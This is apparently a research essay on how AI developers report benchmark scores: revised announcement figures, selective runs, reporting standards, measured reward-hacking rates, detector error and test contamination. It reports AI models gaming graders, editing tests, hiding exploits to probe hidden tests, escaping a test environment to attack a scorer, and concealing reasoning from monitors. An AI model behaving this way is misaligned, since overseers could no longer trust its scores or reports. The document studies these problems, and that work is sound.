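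### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI published the Astra announcement on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and put it back up later that afternoon. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several figures had changed, some more than once.

| Figure | First copy | Later that afternoon | Next day |
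|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of what the available models can do. It would not say why it had withdrawn the page, but maintained that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Some of the changes also went against OpenAI's interests, such as an increase of one to two points for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark.

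Some of the swings look large because the tests are small. FrontierMath's hardest tier has only 41 private problems, so each one is worth about 2.4 points. If OpenAI used that set, the drop from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page listed 99.9%. This change looks like a switch between settings, because ARC Prize's results list 98.6% as the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% as the score at high effort.

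The ExploitBench figure matters more because it changes how much better Astra appears to be than Sol. Astra scored 39.0% on this internal test, which uses 20 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. That is seven times Sol's score if Sol scored 5.5%, but only a little over three times if Sol scored 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. OpenAI's announcement now gives 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI describes the 5.5% as an artefact of a 300-turn limit and mentions the 11.5%. The announcement also once again gives 87.8% for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath.

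Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, found the late changes unsurprising because checkpoints and settings often change in the last days before launch. The archived copies are consistent with both views. Chen would like companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. That would have settled much of the argument. Epoch did something similar for FrontierMath, with a dated changelog that gives the number of problems it corrected and removed.

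### Selective reporting

Choosing which run to report can inflate a score in the same way as choosing the best checkpoint. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, and repeated runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer reports the best of five runs, the published score will average about 62.3%, because the highest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 runs will average about 63.7%.

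If the developer tested its previous model only once, it can therefore report a gain of more than 2 points when nothing has improved. Reporting the average of all five runs would remove the bias, and the average's standard error, 0.9 points, is smaller than a single run's. An outsider who sees only the published score can't tell which method the developer used.

The same thing can happen when a developer picks the best of several settings. OpenAI's announcement at least discloses that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Astra's six effort levels averaged 98.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, and the best scored 99.9%, so the effect there was small. It could be larger on a noisier test.

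Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish results only for the best. Singh and colleagues studied this practice in 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites that work as evidence that companies have tested multiple variants to overfit particular benchmarks, tuning a model to the test at the expense of more general ability. Also in 2025, Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

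Some benchmark organisers now leave developers less room to choose. ARC Prize has decided to publish results from both harnesses, with each condition labelled. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. Every model works in the same published harness, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. They designed it partly in response to recent AI solutions to open problems, which were impressive. But nobody outside the companies knew how many other problems the systems had attempted, so the announcements gave "a numerator without a denominator". On the fixed set, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the four other systems scored zero. These rules bind only the benchmark organisers, so developers can still choose which of their own runs to publish.

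### What reporting standards cover

Several groups have proposed standards for what a developer or researcher should report about a test. One of these, STREAM, applies to benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, although McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could easily extend it to areas such as cybersecurity. It covers only the reporting of a test, not the quality of the test.

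Under its grading requirements, a report should give the number of test items, their type, the scoring method, and how the developer created the grading criteria and checked their quality. If people graded the answers, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, describe any modifications to it and the grading process, and state whether the developer compared its decisions with those of people or other automatic graders. Published tests may not meet even the simplest of these requirements. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that the system card for Astra does not give the number of items in the internal hallucination benchmark.

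The settings STREAM covers are the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques used to get the best performance from the model. The results should include representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the scores under alternative conditions. These details would expose much of the selective reporting described above. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body and including its statement in the report.

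No item in STREAM's checklist covers reward hacking. Comparing an automatic grader with human graders might show that the automatic grader is too lenient, but a developer could meet every requirement without reading how the model passed. The standard calls for one example item and response, not the transcripts. This gap may matter less for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which leave a model less room for exploits than a coding environment does.

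VERSIO-AI, a proposed 13-item checklist, comes from a study of a different problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models and found that the typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time, which could easily give readers too low an opinion of what AI can do. The papers also often left out basic settings. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, and only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the test. The checklist is based on the choices that determine how well a model performs, such as its version, reasoning mode, tools, harness and prompts.

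The checklist's focus on configuration limits how much it can reveal about reward hacking. If a paper reports that a model had internet access, readers know it could have looked up the answers, but they need the transcripts, or a count of the exploits in them, to know whether it did. VERSIO-AI also focuses more on scores that are too low because the model had too little help, whereas reward hacking makes scores too high.

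*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious of the three, a schema that combines information about benchmarks, models and individual test runs in one record. The researchers based it on 52 papers and a series of interviews, then applied it to about 100,000 published results. For each result or benchmark, their software checks whether someone has the settings needed to re-run the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

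At least one basic setting needed for a re-run was missing from 96.5% of the results. These settings are the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) and the token limit. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, they also include the harness, evaluation plan and limits. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside party. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers 0.0%. Much of this data comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so it may miss settings that a developer put in a footnote or a PDF, which a reader would have to find before re-running the tests.

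The schema partly recognises reward hacking: its framework lists "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the matters to deal with before a test. But none of the four automatic checks measures it, so a score could satisfy the check for re-running even if most of the passes behind it were exploits. Any of these standards could close the gap by adding entries for how many passes were reviewed, who or what reviewed them, and how many were found to be exploits.

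## Measured rates of reward hacking

If developers also reported the number of exploits, readers would still need to know how the developers counted them. In the invented example, the new model passed 80 of 100 problems, 12 of them by an exploit, so it hacked in 15% of passes or 12% of attempts. If it also tried an exploit on 8 of the 20 problems it failed, the rate rises to 20% of attempts. A developer could call any of these its hacking rate. Readers could work out the 12 exploited passes from either of the first two rates, but subtracting 20 points from the score would be too much, because the 8 failed exploits never added to it.

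### What a rate has to specify

A hacking rate is the share of attempts, or of passing attempts, in which a detector found reward hacking. To interpret the rate, a reader needs to know the denominator, what counted as a hack, how the detector worked, which tasks the model attempted and what instructions it had.

Definitions differ mainly in how they treat failed attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action that aims at a shortcut, whether or not it works. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action only if the developer or user did not intend it and it scores highly. If a model edits the test files and the grader then restores them, the edit counts under AISI's definition but not under the other.

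Detectors also vary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, describes its detector in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three AI models read each transcript with a list of known cheats for that benchmark, and each rates from 1 to 10 its confidence that the transcript shows cheating. CAISI reported a case if the average was at least 5, so a different cut-off would have produced a different rate from the same transcripts. The detector became more reliable when CAISI gave the reviewing models the intended solution to each task.

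*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead used fixed rules to detect reward hacking. One rule flags any run that opens a folder of grader data. It flagged a run in which OpenAI's o3 copied a list of answers rather than searching a 50 MB log for them.

Task difficulty also matters. When Thaman made the honest solution harder but left the available exploits unchanged, o3's reward hacking rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from no detected exploits to a rate of 1.8%, although that increase is too small to be significant on its own.

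### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Developers and evaluators measure hacking during training, on the capability test itself, and on tasks they built to tempt the model. The results can be very different for the same model. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, has findings of all three kinds:

| Where Anthropic looked | What it found | What this type of rate is useful for |
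|---|---|---|
| Training | Attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, and successes in about 0.01% | Judging whether training rewarded exploits |
| Capability tests | Two kinds of exploit that no earlier model had used, on tests of AI research | Correcting the score on that test |
| Coding problems with no honest solution | Hacking in 37.5% of cases | Comparing how readily models hack when they cannot succeed honestly |

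The last percentage is 750 times the first, but both may be accurate. In training, most tasks had an honest solution, and the 0.05% covers only one type of exploit. On the impossible problems, the model could only hack or fail. Neither percentage can be used to correct a benchmark score, because neither was calculated from passes on that benchmark.

In one capability test, the model had to speed up training code. It moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section, which made the code look much faster than it was. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded trials with problems like these from the final scores, and people checked every trial that reached the maximum score.

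A low average rate during training can also hide a problem concentrated in one kind of environment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Anthropic model. But some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the behavior spread to other computer-use environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. For a claim about computer use, the rate in computer-use environments would be much more informative than the average.

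Developers may also publish rates of bad behaviour in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.25% of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. The figure covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Many of these actions have nothing to do with a grader, so the figure is not a rate of reward hacking.

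### Cheating on capability tests

CAISI searched its old test records for cheating and had people check each successful case. It found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified by fitting its code to the tests, for example by disabling a check that was causing an error, and that o3 had passed 2 by looking up a later version of the code. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must find a secret string called a flag, GPT-5 found the flag in an online write-up three times, and o3 did so once.

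CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit a specific software vulnerability, had more serious problems. Several models reached the required result without using the vulnerability. GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, which also knocked the server offline and satisfied the grader. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. This suggests that the problem was in the tasks, and that removing them might correct the score with less work than reading every transcript.

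Failed attempts at reward hacking were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench did it, some in most of their runs, but none guessed correctly. Models also edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restored those files before scoring. Counting these failed attempts would make the models look worse without showing that any score was wrong.

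These records come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the rates should not be applied to newer ones. In Cursor's audit, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix for most of the SWE-bench Pro problems it passed. Differences in the benchmark, the model and access to git history could all contribute to the gap between this rate and the earlier ones.

AISI's newer study covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives the sample as 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or 67 runs. This rate counts attempts found by an AI monitor. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating inflated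 the institute's published capability results. Subtracting 14.1 points from GPT-5.4's score would therefore be a mistake.

AISI had misconfigured one task, which made it impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, and the attempt set off a security alert.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer, the tests included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

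METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness, but it did not publish the percentage. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

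The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may understate its ability. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the time horizon. If Sol cheated more on tasks it found hard, the remaining attempts would also overstate its ability.

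This is why METR declined to call any of the figures robust. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has a wide interval, and it depends on METR having found the cheating, because any cheating attempt it missed counted as a success.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided, so an outside evaluation meant to check the developer's claims relied partly on the developer's own scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication.

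Publishing Sol's cheating rate would have helped readers compare Sol with other models, but it would not have been enough to correct the time horizon estimate. Outsiders would also need to know which tasks Sol cheated on, because ten hacked passes on short tasks might hardly change the estimate, while ten on the longest tasks could multiply it.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem of detecting hacks by giving the model a task that it cannot complete honestly. Any pass is then a hack, as long as the task really is impossible. Anthropic has reported results on impossible coding problems in several system cards, both with and without an instruction not to hack. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the *Reward Hacking* summary. Those for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, come from All Things How, a technology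 site.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without an instruction not to hack, Opus 4.7 hacked as often as Opus 4.6 (second column), but with the instruction it hacked two thirds less often (third column). Someone who saw only one of these columns would misjudge how much had improved between the two models.

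The differences may be less precise than they look. All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. In that case, the gap between 45% and 37.5% would be only three attempts, well within the margin of error.

An instruction can also fail or backfire. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, it reduced Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

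These results are hard to follow over time. Neither the Fable 5.1 card nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on impossible tasks in its table of contents. Published figures can also be wrong. Anthropic corrected its impossible-task numbers for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in September 2025, four months after the date of their *System Card* (2025), according to that card's changelog. It had published the correct numbers a month earlier in an addendum for a different model.

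High hacking rates on impossible tasks are a useful warning about hard benchmarks, where many tasks may be too hard for the model and the grader might accept a shortcut. They don't show that a model hacks when it can solve the task honestly.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

Reward hacking rates are rarely comparable when each developer measures them on its own tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead ran models from several companies through the same eight environments, which they published in May 2026. In one, the model works in sales and, on the last day of the quarter, can meet its quota only by logging a sale that does not qualify. In another, the model must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the grader checks only that every answer is present and correctly formatted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grader's code and then invented a summary of the missing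 article.

In two of the environments, the researchers measure how often a model hacks without identifying individual hacks. A customer-service model is supposed to give every customer a link to rate its performance. The researchers measure how often it omits the link with angry customers, subtract the rate for friendly customers, and treat any negative result as zero. If a model left the link out of 30% of angry conversations and 10% of friendly ones, its hacking rate would be 20%.

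All the frontier models hacked at least some of the time in most of the environments. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models are now well out of date, so the comparison of training methods will probably stay useful longer than the ranking. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning hacked more than its predecessor, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding environments and 43% in the others. Since much of that training used coding tasks, the models may have learned to hack there. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see the frontier models' training environments, which they give as one reason they cannot trace the hacking to particular exploits that training rewarded.

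When the researchers also told the models not to use the specific exploit in each environment, hacking nearly disappeared in the sales environment but fell less on coding problems with an incorrect test. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody can list every exploit in advance.

Thaman's benchmark gives models realistic data and programming tasks that can be solved honestly. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, hacked in 0.6% of runs. After pretraining, R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone, while V3 learned mostly from examples. The large gaps are fairly convincing. The smallest figures are less reliable, because some rates for individual groups of tasks are as low as 0.3%, which is lower than a single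 exploit would give with the sample sizes Thaman states.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more. CAISI's *Background* cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which found that more capable models generally hacked more on impossible versions of common benchmarks. AISI saw no clear trend across its five models and thinks the details of training matter more. A developer therefore cannot estimate a new model's hacking rate from its predecessor's, even if it knows how much more capable the new model is.

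### Correcting a score for the detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector reviews the new model's 80 passes in the invented example and flags 13. The number of genuine passes could be higher or lower than the remaining 67, because some flagged passes may be genuine and the detector may have missed some hacks.

Call the number of hacked passes *h*. If the detector catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest passes, the expected number of flags is

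0.80 × *h* + 0.05 × (80 − *h*) = 13

Solving for *h* gives 9 / 0.75 = 12 hacked passes, so 68 were genuine. In general, the estimate is the number of flags minus the false-positive rate times the number of passes, divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. With the same 13 flags, the answer changes a lot if the detector is better or worse at catching hacks:

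| Share of hacks the detector catches | Hacked passes | Genuine passes | Gain over the old model's 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 70 | 6 |
| 80% | 12 | 68 | 4 |
| 60% | 16 | 64 | 0 |

Readers therefore can't tell from a developer's report of "13 of 80 passes flagged" whether the new model improved. Applying the same correction to the old model doesn't help, because the detector would flag about 4 of its 65 passes and the corrected count would be roughly 64 genuine passes in every row.

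Even when the error rates are known, the estimate of 12 has a margin of error of about 6, because the detector's hits and false alarms vary by chance and the numbers are small. The formula also assumes that the detector spots both models' exploits equally well. If the new model's exploits are subtler, its corrected estimate will be too low.

A developer that reports a 5% error rate for its detector should state whether that is the share of honest passes it flags or the share of its flags that are wrong. In the 80% case, the detector flags 5% of honest passes, but about a quarter of its flags (3.4 out of 13) are wrong, because there are far more honest passes than hacked ones.

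Audits can supply the missing numbers if they are large enough. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged runs contained a missed exploit. However, finding none in 50 is consistent with missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. In the invented example, an audit with the same results would confirm about 12 of the 13 flagged passes as hacks, but as many as 4 of the other 67 could also be hacks. The total could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 16, and the gain anywhere from 4 points to zero.

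The developer could have people read all 67 unflagged passes. On a benchmark with thousands of tasks, it would have to rely on a random sample of several hundred.

### Objections to relying on hacking rates

Some people will dispute that a flagged solution was a hack. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi discusses a customer-service test in which the model found an indirect way to change a booking that the rules did not allow it to change directly. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving, but acknowledged that similar behaviour could count as reward hacking elsewhere. The model stopped once the policy stated that the booking could not be changed by any route.

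Clearer rules can prevent some of these disputes but not all, as Poolside's graphics task showed. The developer can count disputed passes separately and publish examples. If reviewers agree that 12 of the 80 passes were hacks and disagree about 3 more, the number of genuine passes is between 65 and 68. A range is less tidy than a single number, but it lets readers apply their own definition. Another reason not to simply accept clever shortcuts, according to CAISI, is that they make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

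A second complaint is that a rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to behaviour with another. Opus 4.7's drop from 45% to 12.5% supports this, and METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how much cheating it sees. These are good reasons not to treat any one percentage as a fixed property of a model. The complaint matters less when correcting a particular score, because the developer can count hacks in the transcripts that produced it. Problems arise if a developer measures hacking with a strict instruction and then runs its benchmarks without one, so it should publish both prompts.

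A low measured rate may mean that the model has become better at hiding its exploits. AISI found that asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In Thaman's study, 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came without an explicit rationale, so a detector that looked only for explicit rationales would miss them. According to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling its visible thinking and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

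AISI tested the detector against a set of hacks that people had identified. This helps, but it only covers types of exploit that someone has already found, so AISI calls its rates lower bounds.

Evaluators can check for reward hacking without having to recognise individual hacks by closing the loopholes and running the test again. When Thaman restricted access to files and made the graders stricter, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could evidently do most of that work without exploits. By contrast, CAISI mentions that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks. A large drop like this is a reason to doubt the original score even if no detector flagged anything, although the restriction may also have cut off legitimate help.

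Finally, reporting reward hacking can hurt the developer that reports it. OpenAI described Sol's misbehaviour in its own system card, and the headline in Transformer was that the model "cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it". A competitor that never looked for hacking, or looked with a weak detector, would have had nothing to report. The article credited OpenAI for its openness, and METR called it reassuring that the company had found and reported the behaviour, but this praise may not make up for the headline.

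The penalty would be smaller if readers treated a missing rate as unknown rather than zero. It would also shrink if an outside body applied one detector to every company's models, as AISI did with its five. Developers would then lose less by publishing their own figures, because the public would already have a comparable number for each developer.

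## Held-out evaluation results

A hacking rate is only as reliable as the detector used to measure it. Held-out results provide separate evidence, and a developer can share them without revealing anything about training. If a model solves tasks that neither it nor the people who tuned it have seen, it must have learned something that applies to new tasks, whatever its reward specification contained. For this reason, ARC Prize has tested selected models on hidden tasks from the beginning.

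A model usually carries an ability over from training to a held-out test, but it can also carry over an exploit. How convincing a held-out result is therefore depends on what was new about the test and who had access to it.

### Degrees of being held out

| What is new | What this rules out | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| The items, but not the type of task | Memorised answers to those items | Heavy practice on similar items, and exploits that work on the same grader |
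| The type of task | Practice on that type | Exploits, if the grader or environment has the same flaws as in training |
| The grader | Exploits that need a flaw in the old grader | Flaws in the new grader, and memorised answers if the items are old |
| The date, with items written after training ended | Training on the items | Practice on similar items, and answers that the model can look up during the test |

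If someone replaced all 100 problems in the invented example but kept the grader, the new model could still pass about 12 of them by the same exploits, and its public and held-out scores would match. A model that has learned to supply its own `run_tests` function can also exploit the `median` grader on any new problem. To rule this out, evaluators need to use a different grader or count the exploits in the held-out run.

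Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish such exploits from contamination by asking whether the model gained information about the answer or changed how the scorer treats an answer it already had. Their proposed disclosure form covers only information about the answer, so a developer could complete it honestly and still have a broken grader.

New test items can also be too similar to public ones. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to another grid. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) believe models are now overfitting even the private puzzles, because these resemble the public ones. This can happen without the developer seeing the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model could generate similar puzzles, solve them, check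 the solutions and train on the results, potentially millions of times.

In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found evidence that the model was already familiar with the ARC benchmark. The model was given grids of numbers without the name of the benchmark or any colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues cannot say how much this familiarity raised scores or whether it was deliberate. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the private games different in kind from the public ones.

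OpenAI's cybersecurity results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate the value of testing models on recent items. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Because models may have seen older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built an internal version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the internal version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

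Contamination could explain part of these drops, but OpenAI does not claim that the two versions are equally hard. Astra still had a clear lead on the recent items, which is the more useful finding. It also discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it could not have learned from published write-ups. Tests like this one depend on knowing when training ended, and Angulo and colleagues point out that developers report their own cut-off dates, which outsiders cannot verify.

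### How answers reach the model

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in training data, or within the model's reach during the test. Angulo and colleagues divide it into five types and argue that holding a test out prevents only direct contamination:

- Direct: the training data contains the test items, perhaps rephrased or translated.
- Derivative: the training data contains the documents behind the items. A private medical test based on published case reports has this problem from the start.
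- Temporal: the model has to predict something that was already known when its training ended.
- Distributional: the items are new, but the model has practised the pattern so heavily that it can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test.

Direct contamination is hard to remove even for a developer that tries. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic deleted documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from a test, as well as documents with more than a 40% overlap with a test, measured in sequences of 20 tokens. It also filtered out canary strings, which are markers that test authors add so that developers can recognise their material.

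Rephrased questions and solutions from AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, remained in the training data despite filtering. On one problem, the model's working ended in 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation and warned that contamination may have inflated the model's AIME score of 92.77%.

A developer can measure distributional contamination without searching its training data. Angulo and colleagues suggest that it choose harmless changes before the test, such as different names and numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and then report the score with and without them. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the model probably relied on the familiar pattern.

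Answers can also leak during an evaluation. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models using web search to look up the answers to benchmark questions, and blocking the website Hugging Face cut performance by about 15%. NIST does not specify which questions the 15% covers. If it covers only those with answers on the site, the effect on the overall score would be much smaller.

A search can reveal a little or a lot about a benchmark question. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes searches that return links that only name the benchmark, a page with the passage behind a question, or a page with both the question and its answer. The passage alone can make a question much easier.

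Anthropic checked whether the model had found answers online during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. It flagged a correct answer if the model had visited a known answer-sheet site, if the transcript contained the words "last exam", or if another model judged that the answer came from an online source. People reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong.

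The owner of a benchmark cannot rule out in advance that a model will obtain the answers during a run, because each run may differ. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to report what the model could access, whether anyone reviewed the transcripts, and whether anyone monitored the boundary of the test environment. They do not count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard.

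Cutting off the network is a much better safeguard, but it can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that the attack targeted the scorer.

Angulo and colleagues also arranged an audit of 38 documents, made up of system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully reported their controls for direct contamination, and none covered all five types. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so these figures are tentative. Even a complete report would not make test results fully reliable, because models may recognise tests or underperform on purpose.

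### Who holds the test

ARC Prize divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can use the public tasks. ARC Prize runs commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which requires sending them to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. The private tasks are the best protected, since only a few trusted parties have access to them. ARC Prize uses them for its competition, not for the published scores of commercial models.

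ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores to detect leaks. Models are more likely to overfit the public tasks, so a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model approaches 100% on both sets.

When an outside party holds the test set, the results can remain valid even if the developer makes mistakes. Anthropic originally stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it explained that it had used a reshuffled split of the combined public training and test sets. Anthropic also replaced a chart of public test scores, which meant little for a model trained on tasks from that test, with the semi-private scores that ARC Prize had reported.

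The model's score of 80.0% on the semi-private tasks remained valid after the correction because Anthropic had not trained on them, although it had trained the model on tasks of the same type. On ARC-AGI-2, for which Anthropic did no specific training, the model scored 37.6%. That benchmark is also harder, so we cannot infer from the difference in scores how much the training helped.

In a well-known case, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a benchmark that outsiders thought was held out. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's funding, which it could not disclose without the company's permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. Epoch disclosed the partnership around the time OpenAI announced o3, but did not disclose the terms of access.

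Those terms became public in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

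The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still see the 50 problems. The concern is reasonable because a company could hire mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar problems without seeing Epoch's solutions. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did either. But a promise not to train on a test doesn't make it held out, because staff could still use its scores to choose between checkpoints.

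The benchmark later grew to 350 problems, 12 of them public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset, so comparisons between its models and other developers' are most convincing on problems whose solutions OpenAI has not seen.

### Independent re-runs

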